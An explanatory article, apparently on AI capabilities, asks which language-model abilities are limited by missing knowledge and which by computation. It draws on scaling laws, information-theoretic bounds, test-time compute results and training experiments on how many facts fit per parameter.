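# Which AI capabilities are limited by knowledge and which by computation

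## What knowledge and computation mean for an AI model

An AI language model can get better at a task by having more information or by doing more computation with the information it has. A task is knowledge-limited when extra computation helps little because needed information is missing, and compute-limited when the needed information is available and extra computation improves the result. Naming the birthplace of a minor painter is mostly knowledge-limited, while multiplying two very long numbers is mostly compute-limited. Diagnosing a patient or finding a flaw in software requires both knowledge and computation.

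The distinction matters in practice because the two limits have different remedies. A user can buy more computation for an existing model within minutes. Supplying missing knowledge takes a search tool, a new round of training, a person with the right experience, or an experiment. So anyone who forecasts that an existing model will show some dangerous capability once people run it for long enough is assuming, often without saying so, that the capability is limited by computation.

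### How developers build a model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the score of the correct token. After trillions of tokens, the parameters hold facts, grammar and ways of reasoning all mixed together. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps), describes this as compressing world knowledge and reasoning habits into the weights. This mixing makes it hard for developers to update one piece of knowledge without changing the rest.

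In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. The grader may be a set of software tests or another model. The training software then adjusts the parameters to make the model more likely to do what it did in the better attempts.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives unusually complete figures for a current system. The larger of its two models has 1.02 trillion parameters, with 42 billion active for any one token. Xiaomi pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens, mostly text, including web pages, books, academic papers and code. Then, at each step of reinforcement learning, the model attempted 1,568 tasks 16 times each, or about 25,000 attempts of roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each. This stage cost $2.6 million and raised the model's score on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, from 58.4 to 72.6.

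Pretraining text contains explicit facts. In reinforcement learning, a grade provides little information about the world beyond whether an attempt worked. Reinforcement learning therefore seems better suited to improving a model's methods than to teaching it facts such as dates, though the model may learn some facts from documents it reads during training.

### Running a model for longer

Inference means running a trained model, and inference compute is the computation this takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that inference takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, while training takes about six. A model with 42 billion active parameters therefore does roughly 84 billion operations per token, not counting those that relate the token to earlier text. Because the amount per token is roughly fixed, the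 model can do more computation on a question only by processing more tokens. Reasoning models do this by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate working that comes before the answer.

Users can now adjust how much computation a model uses to answer a request. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers levels of "reasoning effort" that range from none to max, depending on the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar setting for how many tokens Claude uses. Anthropic explains in a tutorial that lower effort reduces the time for planning, exploring options and checking, but leaves the model's core capabilities intact. It adds that the newest models, even on lower effort settings, often do better than older ones on the highest. If so, giving a weaker model more computation is often a poor substitute for using a better model.

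In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Oxford University researcher Toby Ord compared pretraining to sending someone through school and university, and inference to giving that person more time on the job.

A model can use the extra time in two basic ways. It can put the tokens into one long attempt, in which later steps build on earlier ones (serial use), or make many separate attempts and then pick or combine their answers (parallel use). OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of the reasoning model o1, reports results for both on the AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. With one attempt per problem, each with a long chain of thought, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for the older GPT-4o. Taking o1's most common answer among 64 attempts gave 83%, and ranking 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function gave 93%.

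Parallel attempts pay off only if at least one is right and the selection rule finds it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write this as a product:

$$P(\text{correct submission}) = P(\text{some attempt is right}) \times P(\text{it is chosen} \mid \text{some attempt is right})$$

Five models each wrote three candidate programs for each of 100 problems and then chose among their own programs. Of the 500 submissions, 376 were correct. The researchers then reran only the choice, using the same programs and keeping whichever passed the most sample tests that came with the problem, and 453 were correct. In many of the cases where a model had missed a correct program, it had failed to return a usable choice.

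Selecting the best of several attempts only helps if at least one of them is right. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, it needs about 700 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success. If it has no chance, more attempts won't help. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) concludes that once the easy problems are solved, each new one often requires exponentially more computation, and further progress has to come from putting more work into individual answers.

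### Where an answer comes from

A model can draw an answer from its parameters, look it up or observe it during the task, or work it out.

A model must encode a fact in its parameters and recall it when asked. Either step can fail separately, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the fact is absent. Researchers have had some success in finding and editing where a network stores particular facts, but *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) notes that this does not explain how the model retrieves a fact when asked an ordinary question.

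Retrieval means looking things up in sources such as the web, databases and files. Observation covers what the task itself returns, such as a program's error message. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers connect models to outside databases of recent facts to keep them current without repeating pretraining. But a model can still answer wrongly when it has the right document. Augenstein (2026) reports in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in training.

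Working out an answer means deriving it from the question and what the model has stored or found. Methods that use more inference compute mostly aim to improve this process. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) describes them as often searching for a correct reasoning path rather than relying on the model's inherent knowledge.

### A test for bottlenecks

Researchers can test whether an input limits performance on a task by raising it while holding the other inputs fixed. If performance improves, the input is a bottleneck.

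Research on pretraining gives the test a precise form. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes on datasets of many sizes and measured the loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. They fitted the results with

$$L(N,D)=\left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D}+\frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the experiments. If $D$ stays fixed, a larger $N$ shrinks only the first term, and the loss can never fall below $(D_c/D)^{\alpha_D}$.

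Suppose the training text is 100 million tokens long. With the constants that Kaplan and colleagues report for size and data, the formula gives a loss of about 4.10 for a model of 1 million parameters, 3.68 for 10 million, 3.54 for 100 million and 3.51 for 1 billion. The bottleneck shifts from size to data as the model grows. Adding parameters to the largest model could lower its loss only to 3.50, whereas training it on ten times as much text would lower it to about 2.86.

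The same test works on a finished model. Yang and colleagues held the model, the available information and the grading fixed, and raised the token allowance to up to four times that of a single attempt. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from solving 46 of 60 competition mathematics problems to solving 52. This suggests that computation was one bottleneck, though with so few problems, chance could explain part of the gain. Two other models, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Next, solved none of 30 command-line tasks at any allowance tested.

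A flat result like that is harder to interpret than a rising one. It shows that using more tokens in that way, up to that limit, did not help. The model might lack a fact, a skill, or a reliable way of working with the tools.

Tasks can also have several bottlenecks at once. In the programming experiment, better selection alone raised the number of correct submissions, and better candidate programs would presumably have raised it too. Bottlenecks also change as models improve. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that each scored roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. A token budget that limited one model may therefore be more than enough for its successor, whose performance is then limited by something else.

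### Kinds of missing knowledge

"Missing" can mean several things, and how far computation helps depends on which of them applies.

Some knowledge is written down, but the model has not learned it or cannot recall it. Search is the obvious remedy if the model can access the document. Written knowledge also includes documents that a search may not reach, such as a company's private files or a paper ledger in an archive.

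Other knowledge exists only in people. A technician may see that something has gone wrong with a cell culture but be unable to say exactly how. Practical skill that people have not fully written down is called tacit knowledge. A model can piece some of it together from manuals and accounts of failed attempts. To learn the rest, it needs someone to show or tell it, or it needs practice with feedback, meaning a signal during the task that an attempt has worked.

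Computation is sometimes enough to determine things nobody has yet observed. Astronomers can calculate the dates of the next century's solar eclipses because they know the present positions of the sun, moon and earth and the laws that govern their motion. When the starting conditions or the laws are uncertain, as with next year's election results, calculation gives only a forecast, and someone has to observe the outcome to know it.

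Three questions show how all this fits together.

A model might be asked what year a certain small-town brass band started. If enough pages in the pretraining text gave the year, the parameters may hold it, and the model can answer in a few tokens. If the parameters hold the year but the model fails to recall it, further reasoning may help. If the year never entered the parameters, a closed-book model, one with no search or other outside source, can still improve its guess by reasoning about when such bands were common, but more tokens after that add almost nothing. A single search might find the year, unless the only record is an unpublished document such as the band's minute book.

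Multiplying two forty-digit numbers is about as compute-limited as a task can be. The question supplies the numbers and pretraining covers the rules of arithmetic, but long multiplication by hand takes 1,600 single-digit products and many additions. A model therefore does better when it writes out the steps and checks them, or repeats the whole calculation and takes the most common result. A model that can run a line of code needs hardly any tokens for the same task, so whether a task is compute-limited depends partly on the tools available.

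If nobody has ever removed a particular gene from a yeast strain, no document records whether the strain will grow at 40°C without it. A model can read about related genes and estimate the probability of growth, and more reading and reasoning may improve the estimate. At some point, they can't resolve the remaining doubt, and somebody has to grow the yeast. If the model can order that experiment, the result becomes feedback, and the speed and cost of laboratory work become the new bottleneck.

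### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

For years developers improved their models largely by enlarging pretraining, which added knowledge and reasoning ability together, so there was less reason to distinguish the two. That changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1 and reported that its accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from training after pretraining and from computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times.

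Reinforcement learning belongs partly to each half of Ord's comparison between schooling and time on the job. It is training, because it changes the parameters and the developer pays for it once. But much of the cost is inference, because the model must generate attempts to be graded. For the larger MiMo model, *MiMo-V2.6* attributes 43.8% of the cost of reinforcement learning to generating attempts, 43.5% to updating the parameters and 12.7% to grading. Pretraining does not have the cost of generating attempts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this cost recurs throughout training, because each update changes the model, which must then generate new attempts.

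Part of what a model learns is how to use inference compute, which further complicates the distinction between knowledge and computation. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to separate the effect of this learning from the effect of using more compute. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with an earlier Sonnet that he took to be its starting point. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the reasoning model scored 6 percentage points higher with the same number of tokens. Letting it write up to 30 times as many added another 28 points. The corresponding gains were 9 and 15 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 4 and 45 points on a mock AIME, a mathematics exam. Ord concluded that most of the benefit came from inference scaling, which means using more inference compute on an unchanged model.

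The estimate rests on one pair of models from one company. It is also hard to credit those 28 points to inference, because they required both the tokens and the training. The earlier Sonnet had not learned to use such a long chain of thought, so the same number of tokens would presumably have helped it much less. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely through longer outputs, but points out that it also lets a model do tasks it could not do before with any amount of inference compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that different methods of reinforcement learning level off at different ceilings as compute grows.

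The parameters must stay fixed in a prediction about running existing models for longer. Raising a released model's effort setting from low to max keeps them fixed, but a comparison with the next model in the series involves different parameters, even if the newer model's most visible difference is a longer chain of thought.

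## What theory says extra computation can add

When a model's parameters are fixed and it has no outside source, everything it writes comes from the question, the parameters and the random numbers that help pick each token. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, shows that this limits the model's accuracy no matter how much inference compute the model uses. The limit matters for questions like a stranger's birthday but doesn't restrict accuracy on a mathematical theorem.

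### A limit that does not depend on the number of tokens

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) start with an idealised kind of question, about arbitrary facts. Each correct answer is an independent random draw from the possible answers, so knowing all the others gives no clue to it. Their main example is birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects people to dates. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

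Now suppose someone puts a question $c$ to a trained model and lets a procedure query the model $k$ times. Each query can depend on the earlier responses. The procedure could be one long chain of thought or a vote among many attempts, and it can even read the probabilities that the model gives to candidate answers. It has no access to search, tools or people. This is compute-only scaling, and it involves four things: the true answer $A$, the model $\hat p$, the transcript of queries and responses $T_k$, and the final output $\hat R$. They form a chain:

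$$A \rightarrow \hat p \rightarrow T_k \rightarrow \hat R$$

The arrows mean that each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. The true answer affects the model through the training text. After training, the procedure picks each query based on the question and the transcript so far, and the model's response depends on its parameters, the query and chance. Neither step uses the true answer, so if that answer were different but training had produced the same model, the possible transcripts would have the same probabilities.

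The mutual information $I(A;\hat p\mid c)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the model reduces uncertainty about the answer, where one bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, implies that information cannot grow along such a chain:

$$I(A;\hat R\mid c)\;\le\; I(A;T_k\mid c)\;\le\; I(A;\hat p\mid c)$$

The budget $k$ does not appear in the last term, so a million queries have the same ceiling as ten.

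Fano's inequality, another standard result, converts this ceiling into a minimum error rate. Write $I_{\max}$ for the ceiling, the last term above, measured in bits. If there are $m$ equally likely answers, the probability of a wrong output is

$$P_{\text{error}} \ge 1-\frac{I_{\max}+1}{\log_2 m}$$

An answer of "I don't know" counts as an error here.

### An example with 500 possible answers

Suppose a model is asked which of 500 equally likely villages a minor poet came from. Identifying the village takes $\log_2 500$, or about 9, bits of information. The lower bound on the model's error rate is 0.89 if it has no information about the village and 0.55 if it has 3 bits.

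The first of those figures is too generous, because someone who guesses blindly among 500 villages is wrong 99.8% of the time. The simplified formula allows a full bit for uncertainty about whether the output is correct, but there is little such uncertainty when a blind guess is almost certain to be wrong. The full version of Fano's inequality counts this uncertainty exactly and gives 99.8%.

With 3 bits, the full version makes little difference, but the actual error rate can still be far above the minimum, depending on what the 3 bits are about. Suppose two models each have about 3 bits of information. The first model's best guess might be right 45% of the time, with no information to distinguish between the other villages. The second might have only enough information to narrow the poet's origin to a county with about 62 of the villages, so its best guess would be wrong 98.4% of the time.

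In practice, the possible answers are also rarely equally likely. If 70% of such poets came from one large village and the rest were spread evenly over the other 499 villages, the uncertainty would be only 3.6 bits. A model that knew nothing about this poet could be right 70% of the time by always naming the large village. Reasoning about what is typical can therefore help a lot, even when the model lacks the particular fact.

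By the same formula, a model with no information that answers 90% of these questions, with all 500 villages again equally likely, must name a wrong village in at least 79% of all cases. So if thinking for longer makes a model answer more often but no more accurately, it will make more false statements. The theory doesn't predict whether longer thinking makes models answer more often, so recall experiments have to test that.

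In practice, nobody can measure $I(A;\hat p\mid c)$ from a real model. The definition treats the true answer, such as the poet's birthplace, as a random draw and considers all the models that training might have produced, but we observe only one answer and one model. The bound therefore explains why accuracy on obscure facts should level off, but can't be used to predict at what level.

### Why theorems escape the limit

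Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994. Fermat's claim already followed from the axioms of mathematics, so a reasoner with unlimited computation could have proved it as soon as he stated it, without any new observation.

In the notation above, the question $c$ already determines $A$, so there is no uncertainty for the model to reduce, and the mutual information between model and answer is zero. But the minimum error rate is also zero, because the term $\log_2 m$ in Fano's inequality stood for uncertainty about the answer, and that uncertainty is now gone. A model could go from getting every such question wrong to getting every one right without violating the data-processing inequality.

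Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this is a general failing of the standard theory. Claude Shannon's measure of information, which the inequalities use, assumes an observer with unlimited computation. The program AlphaZero started with little more than the rules of chess and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. By Shannon's measure it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the training program already determine the result.

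They therefore measure information relative to an observer with limited time. For data $X$, they consider every program $P$ that can assign probabilities to the data within $T$ steps, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

$$P^*=\arg\min_{P}\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

The length of the best program, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity of the data. It measures how much structure this observer can learn from the data. The other term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to the observer. A list of random passwords has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. A collection of well-written algorithms has much more epiplexity, because learning its patterns takes a longer program.

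Under these definitions, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a random seed into a much longer string. If it turns 128 random bits into a million, the output still contains only 128 bits of information by Shannon's measure. Finzi and colleagues prove that for a good generator, an observer limited to polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input length) faces nearly as much uncertainty as if the whole string were random. The information created this way is randomness rather than insight. Such generators are widely believed to exist, but this is unproven.

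An experiment with cellular automata also shows computation producing structure. The automata were rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that all updated at once by a rule based on each cell and its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues started with random rows of 64 cells, ran three rules for 48 steps each, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models quickly learned to predict well under rule 15, kept improving as training continued under rule 54, and made no progress under rule 30. The first row determines the last under all three rules, so by Shannon's measure, no uncertainty remains about the last row once the first is known. The rules differ only in how hard the last row is to compute.

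### How the two arguments fit together

Computation can increase usable information, but two papers disagree about whether this violates the data-processing inequality. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) says it does, giving the example of decrypting an intercepted message, which creates usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) responds that processing only makes existing information more usable, which leaves the inequality intact. The second description seems better, because the inequality is a theorem about Shannon information, which processing cannot increase even when usable information rises.

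Another experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows both limits. They ran rule 30 for four steps on random rows of 32 cells, hid the first few starting cells, and trained models to predict the result from the rest. With $h$ cells hidden, the models' loss fell to about $h$ bits and stopped there. No calculation can reveal the values of hidden random cells, so those $h$ bits of loss come from missing knowledge. But the compute that models needed to reach $h$ bits grew exponentially with $h$, apparently because they had to account for all $2^h$ possible values of the hidden cells.

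Epiplexity does not show how much a finished model gains from thinking longer, because the experiments varied training compute and the theory sets one time limit for training and use combined. It is also of little use for a single theorem. The definition allows any short program, so the best description of one true statement is a program that prints "true". The measure becomes useful for a large family of problems, where no short program can list the answers.

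Research on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, bears more directly on inference. A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, a 2024 paper, explains that without intermediate tokens, the number of layers limits how many operations can happen one after another. With $T$ intermediate tokens, the number of sequential operations can rise to $T$, because each token can build on the one before. Repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number seems to require such a sequence.

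How long the chain of thought must be depends on the problem. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) found that a chain adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Chains of polynomial length let transformers solve exactly the problems in the class P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers with no limit on chain length can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

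These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. Kalai and colleagues give an example of the difference training can make. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which its developer had trained to reason, spelled out the word and counted one D. The question contained all the information either model needed. R1 has different parameters from V3, so the gain is not an example of inference scaling.

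A task can also require too much computation to be practical. Kalai and colleagues list computational hardness as a cause of error separate from missing facts, with decryption as their example. A long encrypted message may contain enough information to identify its 128-bit key, but trying every key at a trillion per second would take about $10^{19}$ years. The task is compute-limited in principle, but no realistic number of tokens would solve it by that method.

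### How knowledge saves computation

Knowledge matters even when the question determines the answer, because a model can use it to decide where to look. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, work out how much this helps when a checker can recognise a correct solution. A program that has studied no mathematics can in principle prove any provable theorem by listing all possible proofs and checking each one, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

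A model can find a solution faster by trying likely ones first. If a solution takes $T$ steps and the model gives it probability $p$, a good search needs roughly $T/p$ steps to find it. Each bit of relevant information doubles $p$ and so halves the number of steps. Achille and Soatto calculate that ten well-chosen bits in a prompt, perhaps the name of a useful technique, can make a search about 1,024 times faster.

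If a model gives a 1,000-step proof a probability of $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion, finding it by search would take around $10^{15}$ steps. With 30 more bits of relevant knowledge, it would take about a million. Knowledge and computation can substitute for each other on a task like this, but making up for 30 missing bits takes a billion times as much computation.

Achille and Soatto warn that a large enough search can succeed even if the model has learned no strategy that would help on other tasks. They also limit their results to tasks with a checker. Without one, picking the right proof from everything the search produces is a separate problem.

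### Which real tasks resemble which model

Formally, a task is knowledge-limited (or "information-limited" in some papers) when the question leaves the answer uncertain and the model has little information to reduce that uncertainty. It is compute-limited when the question and the model together contain enough information to determine the answer, but the model has not yet worked it out.

Some facts are close to arbitrary, such as phone numbers, random passwords, the settings in a company's private files and many details about people who are not famous. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all three invented one. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) contrast such facts with systematic ones like arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule that covers cases it has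 never seen. They find no statistical reason for pretraining to lead to false statements about systematic facts.

Proofs, chess positions and long calculations resemble theorems. So does finding a fault in a short program when the prompt contains all the code and a full description of what the program should do. If the fault depends on how an undocumented outside service behaves, the task contains something much closer to an arbitrary fact.

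Many facts fall in between because they are connected to other facts. A model that cannot recall a person's birth year may be able to work it out from the year they died and their age at death. A chemist can estimate one compound's boiling point from those of similar compounds. The idealised theory treats facts as independent, which rules out this sort of inference, so it understates how much thinking can help with well-connected facts. The theory also counts a fact as present if the parameters encode it at all, so a failure to recall a fact is limited by computation whenever more thinking would recover it.

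Practical questions often require both knowledge and computation. To tell a nurse how fast to run a drip, a model must know or look up the recommended dose of the drug, then calculate the rate from that dose, the patient's weight and the concentration in the bag. More computation can correct a mistake in the arithmetic, but the answer will still be wrong if the model has the wrong dose.

### What changes with tools, search and experiments

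The data-processing bound still holds when the model has an outside source $O$, but the ceiling now includes what that source contains:

$$I(A;\hat R\mid c)\;\le\; I(A;(\hat p,O)\mid c)$$

If a web page names the poet's village, the ceiling rises to the full 9 bits. Extra tokens can then help the model find the page and read it correctly, so a knowledge-limited question becomes compute-limited. Later experiments with search tools test this directly. If no source the model can reach has the answer, searching for longer can't supply the missing information, just as thinking for longer can't.

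Some tools, such as a calculator, supply computation rather than facts about the world. *T1* (2025) proves that such a tool can also replace stored knowledge when the task is checking sums. In its idealised setting, a model with no tool has to memorise a table of sums to make almost no errors, while a model with a tool that checks whether $a+b=c$ need not store any of the table. Parameters, tokens and tools can substitute for one another on this task, but a calculator would not help a model name the poet's village.

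Feedback can make it possible to find an arbitrary fact by search. Nobody can deduce a randomly chosen four-digit code, but if the lock allows unlimited attempts, a simple program will find the code within 10,000 tries. Each refusal provides a little outside information by ruling out one code. If the lock allows only five attempts, the chance of success is 1 in 2,000, however much computation goes into choosing them.

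Theory can also give the minimum number of experiments needed to answer a question. Suppose exactly one of 500 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and nothing in the literature suggests which. Testing them one at a time would take about 250 tests on average. If the compounds do not interfere with each other, a researcher can instead mix half of them together, test the mixture, and keep halving the group that must contain the active one, which takes nine tests at most. A model can find this plan by reasoning alone, but more reasoning cannot guarantee an answer in eight tests, because eight yes-or-no results can distinguish only 256 possibilities. If each result has a 10% chance of being wrong, it provides only about half a bit of information, and a reliable answer takes roughly 17 tests or more.

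## Training experiments on stored facts and reasoning

Outsiders cannot tell how much information a commercial model's parameters hold, partly because they don't know what its training text contained. So researchers train their own models, usually small ones, on text they control. They can then measure how much of that text the parameters retain. They can also vary the model's size and the amount of text to see which matters more for facts and for reasoning.

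### How much a parameter can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. A program picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun at random from fixed lists, so a model could not work out one of these facts from another. The lengths of the lists determine how much information a model has to store. Storing one of 67,200 possible birth dates takes 16 bits, one of 300 universities takes about 8, and a whole biography takes about 48, not counting the name.

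After enough training, models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of this information per parameter. They could also use it to answer questions, so they had done more than memorise sentences.

Sufficient training meant about 1,000 exposures to each fact. With only 100 exposures, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. When the training data also contained seven junk tokens for every useful one, the models with 100 exposures stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge, although at 1,000 exposures the loss was only a factor of 1.3. Adding a special marker to the start of each useful passage, similar to a trusted website's name, reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Developers can therefore get a model to store more rare facts without making it larger.

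Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and calculated how much the trained models would help compress those strings. Any saving had to come from information in the parameters. The two estimates use different data and counting methods, so the gap between them is not surprising.

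Neither figure depends much on the precision with which each parameter is stored. Morris and colleagues got 3.5 bits with 16-bit parameters and 3.8 with 32-bit ones. Allen-Zhu and Li found that cutting trained models to 8 bits per parameter caused no loss, but cutting them to 4 bits reduced stored knowledge to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Suppose a developer wants a model to store a billion unrelated facts of 9 bits each, which is about the information needed to pick a founding year from a 500-year span. At 2 bits per parameter, the model needs

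$$\frac{10^9 \times 9}{2} = 4.5 \times 10^9$$

or 4.5 billion parameters for these facts alone. At 3.6 bits it needs 2.5 billion, and at the 1-bit rate for rarely seen facts it needs 9 billion. A model with only 1 billion parameters could hold at most 222 million of the facts at the 2-bit rate, and no amount of inference compute would recover the rest.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. If so, a trillion-parameter model that lacks a published fact probably lacks it because the training text repeated it too rarely, not because the model ran out of space. But this extrapolates far beyond the model sizes tested. The random-string estimates come from models of up to about 7 million parameters, and Xiaomi's larger MiMo model is about 150,000 times that size.

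### Equal-compute curves for facts and code

Developers have to divide a fixed training budget between parameters and text. At six operations per parameter for each token, the total is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

for $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens. A budget of $6\times10^{18}$ operations will train a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, or a 1-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens.

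An equal-compute curve plots loss against model size for many models trained with the same amount of compute. It is usually U-shaped, because the smallest models have too few parameters and the largest are trained on too little text. The lowest point on the curve shows the best model size for that amount of compute.

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, drew separate curves for factual questions and code. They used nine compute budgets, from $6\times10^{18}$ to $3\times10^{21}$ operations, and models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters. The factual tests included trivia questions, exam questions, and a reading test with the passages removed so that models had to answer from memory. The code tests ranged from short functions to changes in large projects.

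For each budget, the researchers compared the best model size for each skill with the best size for general text, which they took from Meta's work on its Llama 3 models. The best models for factual questions were larger and trained on less text, while the best models for code were smaller and trained on more. The researchers formed this hypothesis on one set of tests and confirmed it on another, and it held for every test they used.

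The training text might have caused the difference, since about 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code. To check, Roberts and colleagues trained more models at the smallest compute budget, varying the factual share from 22% to 85% and the code share from 11% to more than 80%. Raising the share of relevant text increased the best model size for both skills, so the mix explained part of the difference. But at equal shares, the best model size was still larger for factual questions than for code, and it grew faster as the share rose. The best sizes matched only when the text contained about 2.1 times as much code as factual material.

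Roberts and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to compress than code, where a model can use one rule of a programming language in millions of programs.

The researchers used code as a stand-in for reasoning because reasoning is hard to define. Code is an imperfect stand-in, since programmers also have to remember the names of library functions, and proofs or diagnoses may scale differently. They scored each model by the probability it gave to the correct answer, without letting it write a chain of thought. The experiment therefore shows how best to spend training compute, but not how much each skill would gain from inference compute.

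The effect may also be smaller in the largest models. Changing the mix of skills in the evaluation text moved the best model size by more than 30% at the smallest compute budget, but by only a little over 10% at the three largest. Pretraining the larger MiMo model took about 2,500 times as much computation as the experiment's largest budget, by the formula above with active parameters for $N$. Repeating even the check on data mix at the higher budgets would have required training more than 1,000 additional models.

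Another way to separate the effects of size and text is to hold the size and training method fixed and remove part of the text. *LittleLearner* (2026) trained one model on elementary-school material and another on unfiltered text. On science questions from the quiz show Jeopardy, the restricted model did much worse on questions beyond the elementary curriculum than on those within it, while the other model did about equally well on both. The restricted model also did worse on mathematics beyond the school standards its training covered. Mathematical skill therefore depends on knowledge too, because a model has to learn methods before it can use computation to apply them.

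### Facts per parameter over time

Newer models often match older ones that are many times larger. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures this with "capability density", which is the size a reference model would need to match a model's scores, divided by the model's actual size. A 4-billion-parameter model that matches an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months.

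Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested whether the number of facts per parameter has risen in the same way. The study compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it gives weaker evidence about causes than a controlled training experiment, but it covers much larger models. The test has 1,400 questions, such as when a little-known museum opened or what a rarely cited computer scientist works on. Li used six reference models of increasing size to divide the questions into seven tiers of obscurity. For example, a question went into the third tier if a 32-billion-parameter model answered it correctly and a 7-billion-parameter model did not. Questions that all six models got wrong went into the last tier.

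Li then tested 93 models with public weights, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.159\,\log_{10} N + \text{constant}$$

The line has an $R^2$ of 0.91, so size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. Every tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. On this line, a typical 3-billion-parameter model would answer about 32% of the questions, and a 1-trillion-parameter model about 72%. Letting models reason before they answered added only 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models.

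Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Among models of the same size, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). If factual knowledge had followed the Densing Law, the rise would have been about 1.29 points a month. The data are consistent with anything from no improvement to a gain of about 4 points a year.

Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, rose by about 2 points a month among models of the same size. Scores on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, rose by 0.03 points a month, although only 10 models had published scores. Developers seem to have found ways to fit more reasoning into a given number of parameters, but not a larger number of obscure facts.

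How likely a model is to know a fact seems to depend on how often its training text states that particular fact. People often mention a famous bridge, for example, without saying when it opened. For things with Wikipedia articles in at least 16 languages, the tested models gave the correct name 73% of the time on average but the correct founding year only 47% of the time.

#### How far to trust the result

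Li, the study's only author, works at the company Pine AI. AI agents produced the first version in about four days in April 2026, and nobody reviewed it before Li posted it. Two outside researchers, writing as Sturb and LawrenceC, re-ran the analysis in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. They found that the scoring code contradicted the paper and inflated the scores of small models. They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong.

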